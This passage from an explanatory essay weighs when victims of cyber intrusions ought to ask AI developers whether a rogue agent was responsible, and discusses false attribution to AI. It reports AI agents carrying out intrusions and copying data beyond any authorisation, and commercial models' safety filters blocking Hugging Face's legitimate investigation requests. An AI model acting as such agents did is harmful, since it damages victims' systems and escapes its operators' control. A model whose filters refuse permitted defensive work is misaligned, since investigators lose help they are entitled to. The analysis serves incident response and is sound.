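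The threshold depends heavily on the case. At the freight company, the analyst had already stopped the copying, so an answer might save only $20,000, which would put the threshold at 1 in 20. It would be much lower for a victim whose attacker was still active, because identifying the agent's operator could stop the attack.

The chance of learning the truth may also be lower than 0.5, because a developer may not recognise its own agents' work, as with RubyGems. If d were 0.05, the threshold in the first example would rise to 1 in 100. A victim who doesn't know which company to ask would have to send several enquiries, which also raises the cost.

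Preparing a useful question can take time. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse its records in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own servers. A small company without that option might spend well over 500 dollars before it had a specific question to ask.

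If the victims of all 20,000 intrusions in Verizon's sample made enquiries, they would spend 10 million dollars. Assuming ten of those intrusions were rogue AI cases, they would avoid losses of about 5 million. If only the 460 victims of apparently purposeless intrusions made enquiries, they would spend 230,000 dollars and, assuming five rogue AI cases, avoid losses of about 2.5 million. The second policy is clearly better, and it would send far fewer enquiries to the companies that have to search their logs.

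A company may fail to recognise its own agent, so its denial does not rule the agent out. If the company would recognise the agent only half the time, a denial halves the odds that the agent was responsible. An investigator who put the probability at 50% before asking should still put it at about 33% afterwards.

### Blaming an AI by mistake

Suppose a clue appears in every intrusion by a rogue AI and in 10% of all other intrusions. Among 20,000 intrusions, ten of them by rogue AIs, about 2,010 would show the clue. An investigator who blamed a rogue AI each time would be wrong in 99.5% of those cases. The clue could still justify an enquiry, since the chance that a rogue AI was responsible would be about 1 in 200, well above a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

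The most serious risk of wrongly blaming an AI is that the real attacker gets away. If the freight company's lead decides that a stray agent copied the database, he may assume that nobody will sell it, and so may not warn customers or look for a hidden way back into the network. Until the logs match, the company should protect itself as though a criminal had done it, even while it investigates whether an AI did.

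Some people would gain from blaming an AI, and doing so doesn't require much skill. An employee who stole a customer list could say that his agent copied it without permission, and a firm that spied on a competitor could blame its agent too. A criminal could put "oai" in a few file names to send investigators to the wrong company.

Developers may also prefer to talk about what their models did instead of what their managers decided. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools said that describing the Hugging Face attack as an AI acting on its own drew some of the blame away from OpenAI, even though people had chosen to switch off safeguards. His objection, like Marcus's, is about responsibility and is not evidence that OpenAI was wrong about what carried out the attack.

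There seems to be no confirmed case since July 2026 of someone blaming a rogue AI for an incident that people had directed, although news coverage could easily have missed one. An earlier dispute comes fairly close. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that several security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated Claude's independence in the espionage campaign, and that some suspected the claims were marketing. But Anthropic had always said that people were behind the campaign, so the dispute was about how much of the work those people had done.

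The apparent lack of false accusations against AI systems is only mildly reassuring, because in most of the well-known rogue AI cases the developer admitted that its own model was responsible, which made a mistake unlikely. Victims and suspects will probably blame rogue AI more as the idea becomes familiar, often without logs to support the claim. Someone who says "my agent did it" should usually be able to produce the agent's instructions and a record of its actions. If he has them and won't show them, investigators have good reason to doubt him.
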